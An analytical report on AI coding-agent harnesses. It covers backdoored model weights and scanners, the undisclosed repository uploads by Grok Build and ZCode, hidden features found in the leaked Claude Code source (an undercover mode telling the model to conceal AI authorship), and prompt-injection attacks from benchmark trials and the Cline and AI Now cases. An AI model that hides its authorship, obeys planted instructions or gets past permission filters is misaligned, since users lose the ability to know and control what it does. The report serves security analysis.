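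The weights can still contain a trigger. The *SilentCall* models had no connection to their publisher and uploaded the credentials anyway, by way of the harness. Users would not easily have spotted it from the replies. Insecure code needs no connection at all. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. Luria traces the gap to the weights, so moving the model to a private server would not close it. (Luria's company, Hirundo, sells the treatment that it says did.)

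Gold compares open weights to "compiled binaries", programs that people can run but not easily read. If anything, weights are harder to inspect, because a skilled engineer can take a compiled program apart and find the instruction that checks for a certain date, while a model's weights contain no such instruction. Syros and colleagues note that no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors.

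Some partial tests for backdoors exist. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then looks for phrases that disturb its internal workings in ways typical of a trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That result is for backdoors with a fixed output, and the scanner works less well on those with variable output, such as insecure code. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors, but only in two very small models.

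Both methods need the weights, so customers can't use either on Claude or on the GPT models whose weights OpenAI hasn't released. Gold therefore trusts the models that outsiders can examine least. This is consistent, because Gold relies on the companies' incentives rather than on inspection. But open-weight models are easier to audit, even though nobody can read them like source code.

Gold would trust a fully open model, published with its training data and code. Souly and colleagues had those materials for Pythia, an older model whose developers also published intermediate versions and the internal state of the training process. The researchers could therefore restart training from the halfway point, add poisoned data and watch the backdoor form. An auditor with the same materials could remove suspicious documents and train again to see what changed, though this would be very expensive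 for a large model.

An auditor would first have to know which documents to suspect. Hu and colleagues wrote their documents in dozens of styles, including changelogs, forum answers and manual pages. A person could read one in a published dataset without noticing anything wrong.

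## What closed coding agents were found to be doing

The argument so far has mostly been about what a closed harness could do. In 2026 outsiders learned some of what three of them actually did. Anthropic accidentally exposed the source of Claude Code in March, and many people read it. In July a researcher recorded Grok Build uploading whole repositories to SpaceXAI, and in September a developer caught ZCode packing up users' projects for Z.ai. (Grok Build was then SpaceXAI's terminal program. By December SpaceX had given the same name to Cursor, as Smith reports in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (2026).)

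### Grok Build and the file it was told not to read

The researcher, who publishes as cereblab, tested version 0.2.93 of Grok Build on a Mac. The program encrypts its traffic, so cereblab used mitmproxy, a tool that sits between a program and the internet and decrypts and records each request before passing it on. This works only if the program accepts mitmproxy's security certificate, which Grok Build did. The test files contained unique made-up strings, so cereblab could trace any that appeared in the traffic to a single file.

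Reports differ slightly on the date. The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users* says cereblab published its write-up on Saturday, which was 11 July, while Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* dates the captures to 12 July. The write-up, *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026), gives only the month, but readers were commenting on it by 13 July.

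The captures showed Grok Build sending data by two routes. The first was its requests to the model, which contained the text of files the agent had read, as they would with any hosted model. One of those files was a `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords, and Grok Build sent the fake API key and database password in it without masking them. The second route led to a storage service and, according to names inside the program, to a Google Cloud bucket called `grok-code-session-traces`.

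To see what went to storage, cereblab planted a marked file in a real project and told Grok Build to reply "OK" without reading or opening any files. The agent uploaded a git bundle, a single file that packs a repository's tracked files together with their history. Running `git clone` on the captured bundle restored the whole project: 47 files, four commits and the planted file with its marker intact. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

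The harness's own code made the copy, and neither instructions to the model nor permission prompts restrict that code. The captures don't show that the model ignored its instructions. In a separate run with a similar prompt, the marker from the forbidden file never appeared in the traffic to the model.

The largest test used a 12 GB repository of random files that the agent had no reason to read. During the session, 192 KB went to the model and 5.10 GiB went to storage, and the storage server accepted every piece. cereblab stopped recording while the upload was still running, so the test doesn't show that all 12 GB would have arrived.

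The ratio between those two figures, about 27,800 to one, mostly reflects the size of the repository that cereblab chose. The bundle from the 47-file project was only 152 KB. Press reports emphasized the ratio, and The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud* presents it as how much more Grok Build sent than the task required. The figures are more useful as evidence that the upload didn't depend on what the model read, since 5 GiB of random data can't fit into 192 KB.

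Other users found signs of the same behavior. A commenter called wetlink, running an identical copy of the program, found 339 queued uploads from four repositories in its local logs. In one session, the program had treated the user's entire home directory as the repository. Willison quotes someone who ran Grok Build in a home directory and reported seeing it upload SSH keys, a password manager's database, photos and videos. These accounts are weaker evidence than the captures, because a log entry for a queued upload doesn't prove that the data arrived.

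### The settings that worked and the one that didn't

When cereblab turned off Grok Build's "Improve the model" setting and repeated the test, the program still uploaded the whole repository. The server's response also still contained `trace_upload_enabled: true`. The setting controlled only whether the company could train on the data, and users had to guess that turning it off would not stop the upload.

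Commenters on the write-up found that adding `disable_codebase_upload = true` to a configuration file blocked the upload, even when wetlink tried to force uploads on by other means. Elon Musk said that users' privacy settings "are always respected", as The Stack reports, and SpaceXAI said it had respected the choice of users who disabled uploading. That may be true of this setting, but it is a weak defence if hardly anyone knew the setting existed, and cereblab hadn't found it while testing.

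The uploads stopped on 13 July, although cereblab was still running version 0.2.93. The Hacker News reports that six further tests produced no storage uploads. The server was now sending `disable_codebase_upload: true`, and another developer, Peter Dedene, saw the same value on a different account. This value is a server-side flag, a setting on the vendor's computers that changes what an installed program does without an update. A separate analysis found the upload code still present in version 0.2.99, so at that point SpaceXAI could have turned uploads back on just as quietly.

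SpaceXAI also pointed users to a `/privacy` command. cereblab tested it and found that it changed how long the company kept the data, but not what the program sent.

The company made its other responses on X and did not issue a security advisory. It said it had never stored code from business customers with zero data retention, and had switched off retention by default for everyone from 12 July. Musk promised that all data uploaded before then would be "completely and utterly deleted". Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) notes that developers may also have to replace any passwords and keys in the uploaded repositories. Nobody had confirmed that the deletion was complete when cereblab last updated the write-up's opening note on 14 July.

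SpaceXAI hasn't explained why Grok Build uploaded whole repositories, how long it kept them or how many users were affected. cereblab says the captures don't show that SpaceXAI trained on the data, though training coding models is a possible motive for collecting it. The captures also don't show that any employee looked at the data. cereblab didn't test whether Grok Build uploaded files that Git is set to ignore. The claim that SpaceXAI hadn't disclosed the uploads is based on the installation script and the quick-start guide, not on all of the company's documentation.

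The captures do, however, contradict xAI's marketing for Grok Build, which, according to The Next Web, included the claim "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session". That could not be true of any agent that uses a hosted model, even one with no upload code.

### Did the other agents do it too?

cereblab ran a comparison with three competitors. As The Hacker News reports it, Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Gemini CLI sent none in an idle test, but ran into a usage limit before it could finish a realistic task.

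The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, repeated this kind of test in the autumn. Its *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) describes three runs of each program, with marked strings planted in four places. None of the strings left the machine, and no bundle did either. The largest upload outside the model traffic was about 400 KB of usage metrics from Codex, with no file contents. The site used one prompt, one computer and default settings, so I wouldn't rely on this test alone, but its result agrees with cereblab's.

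| Harness | Source in July 2026 | cereblab's test, July | Automated test, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Build | Closed until mid-July | Whole repository uploaded | Not in the test |
| Claude Code | Closed | No bundle | No bundle in three runs |
| Codex CLI | Open | No bundle | No bundle in three runs |
| Gemini CLI | Open | No bundle when idle; other run incomplete | No bundle in three runs |

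Claude Code is closed, but in both tests it behaved like the two open programs. So a closed harness doesn't necessarily collect whole repositories, though the tests covered too few programs to show how common the practice is.

Arize instead read what five vendors promised in their documentation as of mid-July. Cursor also sends more code than a task needs if the user turns on its search index. It uploads the code in chunks, converts them into numerical summaries and then, according to the company, discards the text. Arize doesn't count this as an incident because Cursor tells users about it. That seems right to me, but users still have to trust Cursor to discard the text.

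### ZCode and the archive its owner couldn't open

The ZCode case began when a developer called ferstar, who was clearing space on a 256 GB MacBook Air, noticed that ZCode's data folder took up more than 700 MB. The night before, ferstar had recommended ZCode in a group chat, according to 虎嗅网's *400人维权，智谱吞下苦果* (2026).

The folder contained a 313 MB encrypted file. A status record beside it contained the name of one of ferstar's commercial projects and a count of 564 failed uploads. The project occupied about 10 GB, mostly dependencies (other people's code that it uses). ZCode had left those out and packed the remaining 345 MB.

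The logs didn't say where the file was supposed to go, so ferstar unpacked the application and worked through its code. ferstar (2026), in *Inside ZCode*, reconstructs the process as follows:

1. ZCode asks Z.ai's server for permission to upload. The server replies with temporary credentials, a size limit and a public key.
2. ZCode packs the workspace into an archive and encrypts it with a newly made key. It then encrypts that key with the server's public key.
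3. ZCode sends the result straight to storage at Alibaba Cloud, which notifies Z.ai that it has arrived.

Only the matching private key can unlock what a public key locks. Z.ai kept the private key, so neither ferstar nor ZCode itself could open the archive on ferstar's disk.

ZCode had also saved an unencrypted list of what it packed. One list covered 42,411 files, and 86.6% of the data came from Git's own folder. That included 196.1 MB of cached large files and, as Stan reports, 102.2 MB of Git objects containing the full commit history. A commit history can contain deleted passwords, abandoned work and internal server names.

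ferstar's own post shows that the 313 MB archive had not reached Z.ai and was still in a folder called `pending`, waiting for another attempt. The summary of an early article, Stan's *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (2026), incorrectly says it was uploaded. The server did accept a much smaller snapshot, about 15 KB after compression, of a public 538-file repository that ferstar used as a test.

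ferstar's proof of a successful upload involves code that was already public. The same mechanism also ran on private projects, and other users say theirs were uploaded. The blogger Feng Ruohang reported at least three uploaded files. One company told Chinese reporters that ZCode had packed and uploaded code and server credentials from the company's projects, including nine private repositories. Z.ai says companies' accusations against it are untrue, according to Caixin's *智谱被指未经用户允许上传数据* (2026). Storage records could help settle the dispute, and another company, Taiyuan Chengming, has asked Z.ai for access logs and proof of deletion. Nearly 400 developers joined groups to press various claims.

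ferstar found that the switches in ZCode's settings didn't stop the process. Deleting the archive helped only briefly, because ZCode made another one. In the end, ferstar used the operating system to lock the folder so that ZCode couldn't write to it.

### Z.ai's explanation

Z.ai apologised on 18 September, the day ferstar published. It traced the uploads to a feature that indexed a user's repository so that it could restore a session from a checkpoint, return to an earlier version of the code, and produce a "Repo Wiki" that described the project. Generating a wiki page in the cloud could trigger an upload, and the feature was on by default for a period after launch.

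That accounts for some of what ferstar found. ZCode's code had two triggers, one for updating the wiki and one that fired before every prompt. Checkpoints plausibly explain taking a snapshot before every prompt, since the user may want to undo whatever the agent does next. But the obvious place to store it is the user's own disk, and it's unclear why Z.ai needed a copy.

ferstar goes further and argues that a key only the server can use has exactly one purpose, to let the server read the code whenever it wants. I think this is too strong. Encrypting a file before handing it to a storage company is sensible, since it keeps that company from reading it, and Z.ai could have meant to decrypt the snapshots and send them back on request. The design does show that Z.ai could read anything that arrived. Nobody has shown that it did, and Z.ai says the code never went near its training data.

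Z.ai removed the wiki and disabled the snapshot uploads in version 3.14.0. It also had two outside organisations check its storage. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found no data in the storage bucket, and the security firm NSFOCUS reported that the bucket and its contents no longer existed. By 24 September the company had said its security overhaul was complete, according to TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026). Z.ai also planned new no-retention controls for its hosted models.

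This is better than SpaceXAI's response, which gave users only a promise. But users can't tell from an empty bucket whether somebody copied its contents before emptying it.

### Publishing the source after an incident

Both companies published their source code within days of being caught. Willison presumes that SpaceXAI did so to regain trust.

Releasing the code deserves some credit, because outsiders inspected it straight away. ferstar confirmed that the upload code was no longer in ZCode. Willison looked through Grok Build's 844,530 lines of Rust and found remnants of the uploader, including a function that now only returned an error. SpaceXAI could still restore the feature, but it would have to ship new code, which is harder to do unnoticed than changing a flag.

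The releases are much less useful for finding out what happened before them. Grok Build's repository started with a single commit, so, like ZCode's, it doesn't show when a developer added the uploads or what they said about them at the time. The Stochastic Parrot searched a later copy of Grok Build's source for `disable_codebase_upload`, the setting that had stopped the uploads in July, and did not find it. That copy was therefore different from the program that had uploaded people's repositories.

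Users also have to assume that the published code matches the program they install, unless they compile that code themselves. According to Brethof AI's *Grok Build review*, the public repository is a copy of SpaceXAI's private one, and the company updates the copy every few weeks. The reviewers found telemetry switched off in their own October test. Users who don't compile the code need a reproducible build, which gives anyone who compiles the source exactly the same file. Without one, they have to fall back on watching the traffic.

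### Claude Code's source map

On 31 March Anthropic accidentally exposed about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code by releasing a version whose package included a source map. Source maps help developers trace errors in minified code back to the original, and they can contain the whole original text. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said that no customer data had leaked.

Readers found several things that Anthropic hadn't told its users about. An "undercover mode" for Anthropic employees instructed the model not to reveal in public projects that an AI had written the code. Another setting could add fake tool definitions to requests, to spoil the data for anyone recording Claude's output to train a competing model. The program also checked prompts for swearing and other signs of frustration, and it contained code for unreleased features, including an agent that would keep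 working in the background.

All of this is far less serious than uploading a home directory. Undercover mode mostly affects the people who receive the code, and the fake tools were aimed at competitors. But users who pay by the token, or who want to know why an agent behaves oddly, can reasonably want to know what the harness adds to a request. Penligent made a similar complaint about a hidden mechanism for classifying users.

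Several of these features depended on server-side flags, so a feature's presence in the source code didn't prove that it had ever run on a customer's machine.

### Would published source have caught the uploads sooner?

cereblab and ferstar caught the uploads without published source, and other users could confirm part of what they found, so closed harnesses are not beyond checking. SpaceXAI stopped the uploads within about two days of cereblab's publication, and Z.ai apologised within hours.

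But the checks came late. Before anyone published, wetlink's copy of Grok Build had queued hundreds of uploads, and companies had been using ZCode on live products. The checks also took skill and some luck. If ferstar's laptop had had a bigger disk, the uploads might have gone on for months. cereblab watched the network use of only one process and at first concluded that Grok Build's large uploads were failing, then retracted this after the full capture showed otherwise. wetlink also published a wrong claim about which settings worked, and corrected it after finding that the test environment had interfered.

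Neither vendor made checking especially hard. Grok Build accepted mitmproxy's certificate, and its program file contained readable phrases such as "collecting workspace files". ZCode encrypted its archives but left a plain list of their contents beside them. A company that wanted to hide its uploads could have avoided all of this, or uploaded from only a few accounts, so the harnesses caught so far were probably among the easier ones to catch.

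If the source had been available, somebody could have found the same behaviour on the day of release, though they would still have had to look. Grok Build's code included a component named `xai-data-collector`, and a competent programmer would have found it by searching for "upload" or for storage addresses. The same search in ZCode would have turned up the trigger that fired before every prompt. The source would also have revealed the setting that blocked Grok Build's uploads, which most users needed much more than a post-mortem. I suspect that the main effect would have been on the vendors, who might have hesitated to publish an undisclosed uploader under their own name.

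Users could not have learned from published source code whether the uploader was active for them, because a flag on SpaceXAI's server controlled it. On 13 July the program went from uploading everything to uploading nothing, with no change to its code. Readers of the source could have seen that the program obeyed the flag, but they would have had to capture traffic from a particular account to see the effect of the flag's current value.

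Grok Build and ZCode are both open source now, but the people whose repositories were uploaded still can't check whether anyone at the vendor read their data, trained on it or copied it before deleting it. Checking would require access to systems that neither company has opened.

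## Whether published source makes a harness more secure

Advocates of open harnesses often claim that publishing the source makes a program more secure, as well as exposing hidden uploaders. There is good evidence for this if "more secure" means easier for outsiders to assess, but much less if it means harder for attackers to break into. Readable code makes a program safer only when somebody reads it, reports the faults and gets a repaired version to users.

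### What outsiders could establish about 40 harnesses

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 27 open-source and 13 closed-source harnesses for ten security mechanisms, including network isolation, limits on which files the agent may change, and filters for prompt injection. They checked whether each harness had each mechanism and whether it was on by default.

Two experienced software engineers and three language models (Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.2) answered separately. They worked from official documentation, command-line materials and, where the researchers had it, source code. The models had to cite the lines supporting each answer unless the answer was "unknown". An answer stood if at least three of the five raters gave it, and human researchers settled the 18 cases without a majority.

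For closed products, 69 of 130 combinations (53.1%) ended up as "unknown", compared with 43 of 270 (15.9%) for open ones. The raters' answer on prompt-injection filters was "unknown" for all 13 closed products and 10 of the 27 open ones.

A closed harness marked "unknown" may have an excellent filter that its maker has never described. The figures measure how much an outsider can find out, which is the subject of the first claim, and they strongly support that claim.

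The study counts Claude Code as open, although its licence is closed, because the researchers used a copy of the source recovered from the March leak. Counting it as closed would make little difference to the result. The unknown share in the closed group would then be between 49% and 56%, depending on how many of Claude Code's ten answers the raters could have reached without the source. The study may even understate the unknown share for closed products, since the researchers left out candidates with too little public material to assess.

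Part of the gap comes from poor documentation. Zhu and colleagues recommend that vendors publish a description of each mechanism for each version, and that the program show users which settings are active. A vendor could do both without releasing any code, but outsiders would have to trust that the description is accurate.

### What the attack tests measured

The same researchers also attacked six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Qwen Code and gptme. They wrote 23 coding tasks with legitimate user instructions, then planted malicious material where the agent would find it, such as in project documents or tool output. Separate automatic checks recorded whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker's actions occurred. All six harnesses used the same model, GLM-5.2, and the researchers ran each combination of task, harness and setting ten times,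 for 2,500 trials.

These trials can't show whether open or closed harnesses are more secure. The researchers tested only harnesses whose source they had, which excluded the 12 or so products whose source outsiders can't read. They did test Claude Code, but one product doesn't represent the other closed ones well.

The trials do show how much the settings matter. In the table, "attack success" is the share of checks that found the attacker's action had happened, and "task success" is the share of checks on the user's own task that passed. The tasks differ from row to row, so the rows aren't comparable.

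| Setting | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Task success, off | Task success, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of blocked commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
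| Limits on MCP tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| Prompt-injection filter (gptme only) | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

Automatic approval did the most damage. It also helped gptme and Qwen Code finish many more tasks, but Gemini CLI gained only 2.3 percentage points and Claude Code did very slightly worse. Some users therefore take on a large risk for almost no benefit.

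A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, reviewed the permission requests in these trials instead of a human, so the 29.2% doesn't show how well a programmer would do. With that reviewer, attack success ranged from zero in Qwen Code to 81.7% in Codex CLI. The source of both is public, so something other than publication must explain the difference.

Finding a mechanism in the source doesn't show that it works. Codex CLI's limits on file paths cut attack success from 100% to zero. Claude Code has such limits too, but in these tests attack success was 97.5% whether they were on or off.

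Network isolation stopped nearly all the attacks in its row, but it also stopped agents from downloading packages the task required. Blocking a list of commands raised task success, because some of the attacks would have spoiled the work the user had asked for.

Many users never change a default. Zhu and colleagues confirmed 175 protective mechanisms across the 40 harnesses, and 83 of them are off until the user turns them on. The count excludes automatic approval, which is a risk. Open-source projects can choose permissive defaults as easily as closed-source ones. Brethof AI tested version 2 of OpenCode in October 2026, and its *OpenCode review* reports that the agent edits files and runs commands without asking, except where they involve files that hold secrets or folders outside the project. Claude Code's default auto mode, which uses a classifier, falls between the study's two settings.

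### The security complaint against OpenCode

More than half of Wren's *Stop Using OpenCode* is about security, and it mainly criticizes how OpenCode decides what a command will do. OpenCode is supposed to ask the user before the agent touches a file outside the project, but it detects such attempts by parsing the text of the command. The same action can be written in countless ways, and a text filter will miss many of them. Wren thinks such a filter gives users only a false sense of security, and that the operating system should enforce the limits instead because it can control what a program does however the command is written.

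Wren also dislikes the approval prompt, which offers "yes", "no" and "always", but not "never". When Wren refused to let a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job) use a temporary folder, OpenCode killed the subagent and lost its unfinished work. Users already tire of approving commands, and the risk of losing work gives them another reason to say "yes".

OpenCode's developers concede much of this. In their security policy, they tell users that the permission system "is not a sandbox" and advise anyone who needs isolation to run the program in a container or a virtual machine. The two sides mostly agree about what the prompts can do, but they disagree about whether a program should display prompts that look like a security barrier when they aren't one. I think Wren has the stronger argument, since few users read a security policy before they click "yes".

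The developers who replied to the article mainly discussed caching and said they had already turned off pruning of old tool results. Wren later added a note that OpenCode now checks the file paths in one kind of command it used to miss.

"Nothing but a false sense of security" is too strong, however. In the trials by Zhu and colleagues, lists of allowed commands roughly halved attack success, and lists of blocked commands nearly eliminated it. But the researchers used the same attacks with and without the filter, so none were designed to get around it. Even so, one agent ran a forbidden program through a permitted one, which is the sort of gap Wren has in mind. A text filter is useful against careless or generic attacks, but it won't stop someone who has studied it, and anyone can study OpenCode's filter in its published source.

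### How OpenCode handled reports

Early in 2026 a researcher reported a serious flaw in OpenCode to an email address that nobody monitored. A maintainer who posts as thdxr admitted in January that the project had "done a poor job" with security reports. Usage had grown quickly and the team was overwhelmed. The maintainer promised to get advice, fund a bug bounty and commission audits.

A case from the autumn suggests that the problems persisted. Poireault (2026) reports in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* that the company Pillar Security privately told OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, about a flaw at the end of August. On Windows, a malicious MCP server could run code on a developer's machine while the developer was signing in to the server. Pillar rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. A month later Anomaly replied that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat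 model", though it released a fix on 28 September.

Anomaly published no advisory and did not request a CVE number, the identifier that public catalogues use to list a vulnerability. Automated scanners rely on those catalogues, so they would not have flagged a company's copies of OpenCode as needing an update. Pillar disclosed the vulnerability publicly on 19 October.

Fixing a security flaw without announcing it may be worse in an open project than in a closed one. Anyone can compare the repaired code with the old version, and attackers have more reason to do so than ordinary users. Attackers can therefore learn of the flaw from the fix while users remain unaware of it.

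Anomaly's reply also shows why vulnerability counts are a poor way to compare harnesses. Hyrax (2026) describes a July paper in which the security consultancy NCC Group examined Claude Code, Cursor and Codex and found that vendors and researchers often disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw or a design choice. One vendor can classify a behaviour as a critical vulnerability while another documents it as a limitation. A popular product also attracts more researchers, and therefore more reports, than an obscure one with the same faults.

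In October attackers also broke into an older system behind OpenCode Console, a hosted service where teams can store the keys they use to pay for models. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) cites the company's figure for the number affected and developers' reports of charges they hadn't authorised. The breach did not involve the program on users' own machines, and a review of OpenCode's published harness could not have shown how well the company protected those keys.

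### Flaws in other harnesses

Cline, another open-source harness, used an AI agent to sort bug reports filed on GitHub. According to Krebs on Security (2026), anyone could trigger the agent by filing a report, and the workflow didn't check the report's title for hostile instructions. On 28 January an attacker put such an instruction in a report's title, then exploited further weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. A researcher had warned Cline privately on 1 January and sent several reminders. After getting no answer, the researcher published the details on 9 February.

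The weakness was in how the project managed its repository, so someone who had carefully read the harness's source and found nothing wrong could still have installed the malicious update.

Closed harnesses have had serious flaws too. Besides those Check Point found, Clawdbytes (2026) lists three in Claude Code, which Anthropic fixed in versions 2.0.55, 2.1.53 and 2.1.90. One let commands escape from the project's sandbox. Another let a malicious repository turn off permission prompts before the user had agreed to trust it. The third, which the security company Adversa discovered, made Claude Code stop enforcing its list of forbidden commands when a command had too many parts.

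Researchers can find such flaws without readable source, but it takes longer. In SpecterOps' *An Evening with Claude (Code)* (2025), a researcher worked with the scrambled JavaScript that Anthropic ships. The researcher could not read it methodically, so they searched for telltale fragments, found the pattern that Claude Code used to recognise safe commands, and began testing which commands would get past it.

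After the leak in March 2026, researchers could work on the original source code. Phoenix Security began analysing it the same evening and later reported three flaws that could expose users' credentials. This is the company's own account, and it sells security products, but it fits the idea that having the source code makes flaws faster to find. That also helps attackers, who had access to the leaked code the same day.

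A company can also use public code changes to set the oldest version of a harness its staff may run. *Your Codex CLI Version Is a Security Boundary* (2026) links 12 security fixes that OpenAI made in seven weeks to numbered changes in the public repository. One repaired a control that reported a tool's output as blocked but let it through. The number of fixes alone doesn't show whether the code was carelessly written or the team was diligent.

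### The same flaws in open and closed programs

Two flaws discovered in September 2026 allow a more direct comparison, because each affected several harnesses. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the first, which the company Air Security found in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. These harnesses install plugins from marketplaces that tie each plugin to one reviewed version of its code. They requested that version but never checked that they had received it, an omission that one extra line of code would have fixed. A plugin's owner could therefore substitute different code.

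Manifold Security found the second, in which a hostile repository could make an agent run an attacker's code unless the user had obtained the repository with an ordinary `git clone`. The right-hand column is based on Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*.

| Harness | Source | Plugin flaw, 21 September | Repository flaw, when published |
|---|---|---|---|
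| Claude Code | Closed | Fixed | Fixed, but a second method still worked |
| Cursor | Closed | Not listed | Fixed |
| Codex CLI | Open | Fixed | Still exploitable |
| Gemini CLI | Open | No fix planned | Not listed |
| GitHub Copilot | Open (VS Code extension) | No fix yet | Not listed |
| Goose | Open | Not listed | Fixed |
| Qwen Code | Open | Not listed | Still exploitable |
| Hermes Agent | Open | Not listed | Still exploitable |
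| Grok Build | Open since July | Not listed | Still exploitable |

Google declined to fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the program, so anyone who keeps using it would have to add the missing line themselves.

Both closed products had fixed the main repository flaw by the time Manifold published, but only one of the five open ones had. Two products are too few to show that closed harnesses are safer, especially as both come from companies with plenty of money for security. Still, these cases are some evidence against the idea that publishing the source gets faults repaired sooner. How quickly a vendor fixes faults seems to depend on its staff and priorities, which have little to do with the licence.

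### Many eyes, and how many of them are reading

Open-source developers have long argued that if enough people can read a program, somebody will notice any serious bug. This "many eyes" argument is harder to apply to harnesses, because the largest run to a million lines and some change almost daily. The eleven that Barbaste and colleagues studied total about four million lines. The team first examined eight of them in April, and when it re-examined them three months later, it had to revise three of its observations substantially. A security review would go out of date in much the same way.

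The plugin flaw also counts against the argument. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are among the best-known open-source coding agents, and the missing check was simple. Either nobody noticed the flaw before Air Security did, or those who noticed it kept quiet.

Defenders of open source can reply that one competent reader is enough, provided that person looks in the right place and tells everyone else. People have found most of the flaws above in roughly this way. *I Read the Source Code of Four AI Coding Agents* (Qureshi, 2026) is also the work of a single reader. Published on the day of the Claude Code leak, it compares Claude Code's safeguards with those of Codex CLI, Cline and a program called OpenCode. Its most useful finding was that Codex CLI has the operating system confine its commands, while the other three depend mainly on permission rules and on users paying attention.

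A lone reader also makes mistakes that nobody checks. Qureshi writes that Claude Code has no process-level sandbox, but Phoenix Security lists a sandbox layer among the parts the leak exposed. The "OpenCode" in Qureshi's comparison is a small Go program, not the much larger TypeScript program that Wren criticises. A user choosing a harness could easily apply the article's findings to the wrong program.

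AI models can now help find flaws in published source code, and the best recent evidence comes from PHP, the open-source language behind WordPress and Drupal. According to a timeline quoted by Willison, the security company Wiz found a critical flaw in PHP on 19 August 2026, using its own tool with Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. Within two days, Wiz had confirmed that an attacker could run code on Drupal and WordPress sites without logging in. PHP is one of the most widely used open-source programs in the world, so people had had ample opportunity to find the flaw by reading the code themselves.

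The PHP problem took far longer to repair than to find. Wiz reported it on 24 August, PHP's maintainers acknowledged it four weeks later, and patches came out on 21 October. If AI models produce many more reports, small teams like OpenCode's, which was already overwhelmed, may fall further behind while attackers run the same models on the same code.

The ratings by Zhu and colleagues give some idea of how reliable such reading is for harnesses in particular. The three language models' ratings agreed fairly well, scoring 0.669 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while the two engineers' ratings scored 0.911. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of questions, but they suggest that one model's rating of a harness needs to be checked by a second rater.

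The models may also refuse, as they did when Ng's team asked them to examine its own code. Having an agent read unfamiliar code can be dangerous too. For its *Exploit Brief*, the AI Now Institute built an attack on people who ask Claude Code or Codex CLI to assess somebody else's open-source library. Instructions hidden in the library caused the agent to run the attacker's code on the reviewer's machine. Using an agent to inspect an unfamiliar harness is therefore safer in a container or virtual machine that holds no passwords or private code.

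## Whether the model maker's own harness does better work

Researchers tested several times in 2026 whether a model does better work in its maker's own harness, as many people who use that harness expect. They kept the model fixed and changed only the harness. In most of the tests the model solved about as many tasks either way, though the harness often affected how long the work took and what it cost.

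It is reasonable to expect a model to do better work in its maker's own harness. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company began tuning Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before it released the model. A maker can also train a model on sessions from its own harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites research in which models fine-tuned on one harness's sessions lost as much as 29 percentage points when moved to another.

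A popular statistic also suggests that harnesses matter a lot, but the best and worst of the eight harnesses tested could easily be a few tasks apart by luck. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) cites a test of one model in eight harnesses on 25 tasks, with success rates from 68% to 88%, a difference of five tasks. When Liu and Han repeated a run on 45 hard tasks with nothing changed, 13% of the outcomes typically came out differently.

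### The same 80 tasks in two harnesses

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared model makers' own harnesses with deepagents, a neutral harness that works with several companies' models. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 80 tasks in both deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a harness for developers to build on. GPT-5.5 attempted the same tasks in both deepagents and OpenAI's Codex. Each model attempted every task twice in each harness, and hidden tests checked the results.

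Of the 80 tasks, 61 came from private code repositories and 19 were programming-contest problems published after the models' training data ended, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers.

| Model and tasks | Maker's harness | deepagents | Difference, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% | -1.25 | -10.0 to +7.5 |
| Opus 4.8, 61 repository tasks | 37.7% | 46.7% | -9.0 | -17.2 to -0.8 |
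| Opus 4.8, 19 contest tasks | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 | +2.6 to +44.7 |
| GPT-5.5, all 80 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | -4.4 to +6.9 |
| GPT-5.5, 61 repository tasks | 41.8% | 40.2% | +1.6 | -5.7 to +9.0 |
| GPT-5.5, 19 contest tasks | 100% | 100% | 0 | |

To get the intervals, Arjmandi recalculated the difference 10,000 times, each time on tasks drawn at random from the set with repeats allowed. Each interval covers the middle 95% of the results. With GPT-5.5, Codex is therefore unlikely to lead by more than about 7 points on average, and deepagents is unlikely to lead by more than about 4. With Opus 4.8, the limits are 7.5 points for Anthropic's harness and 10 for deepagents.

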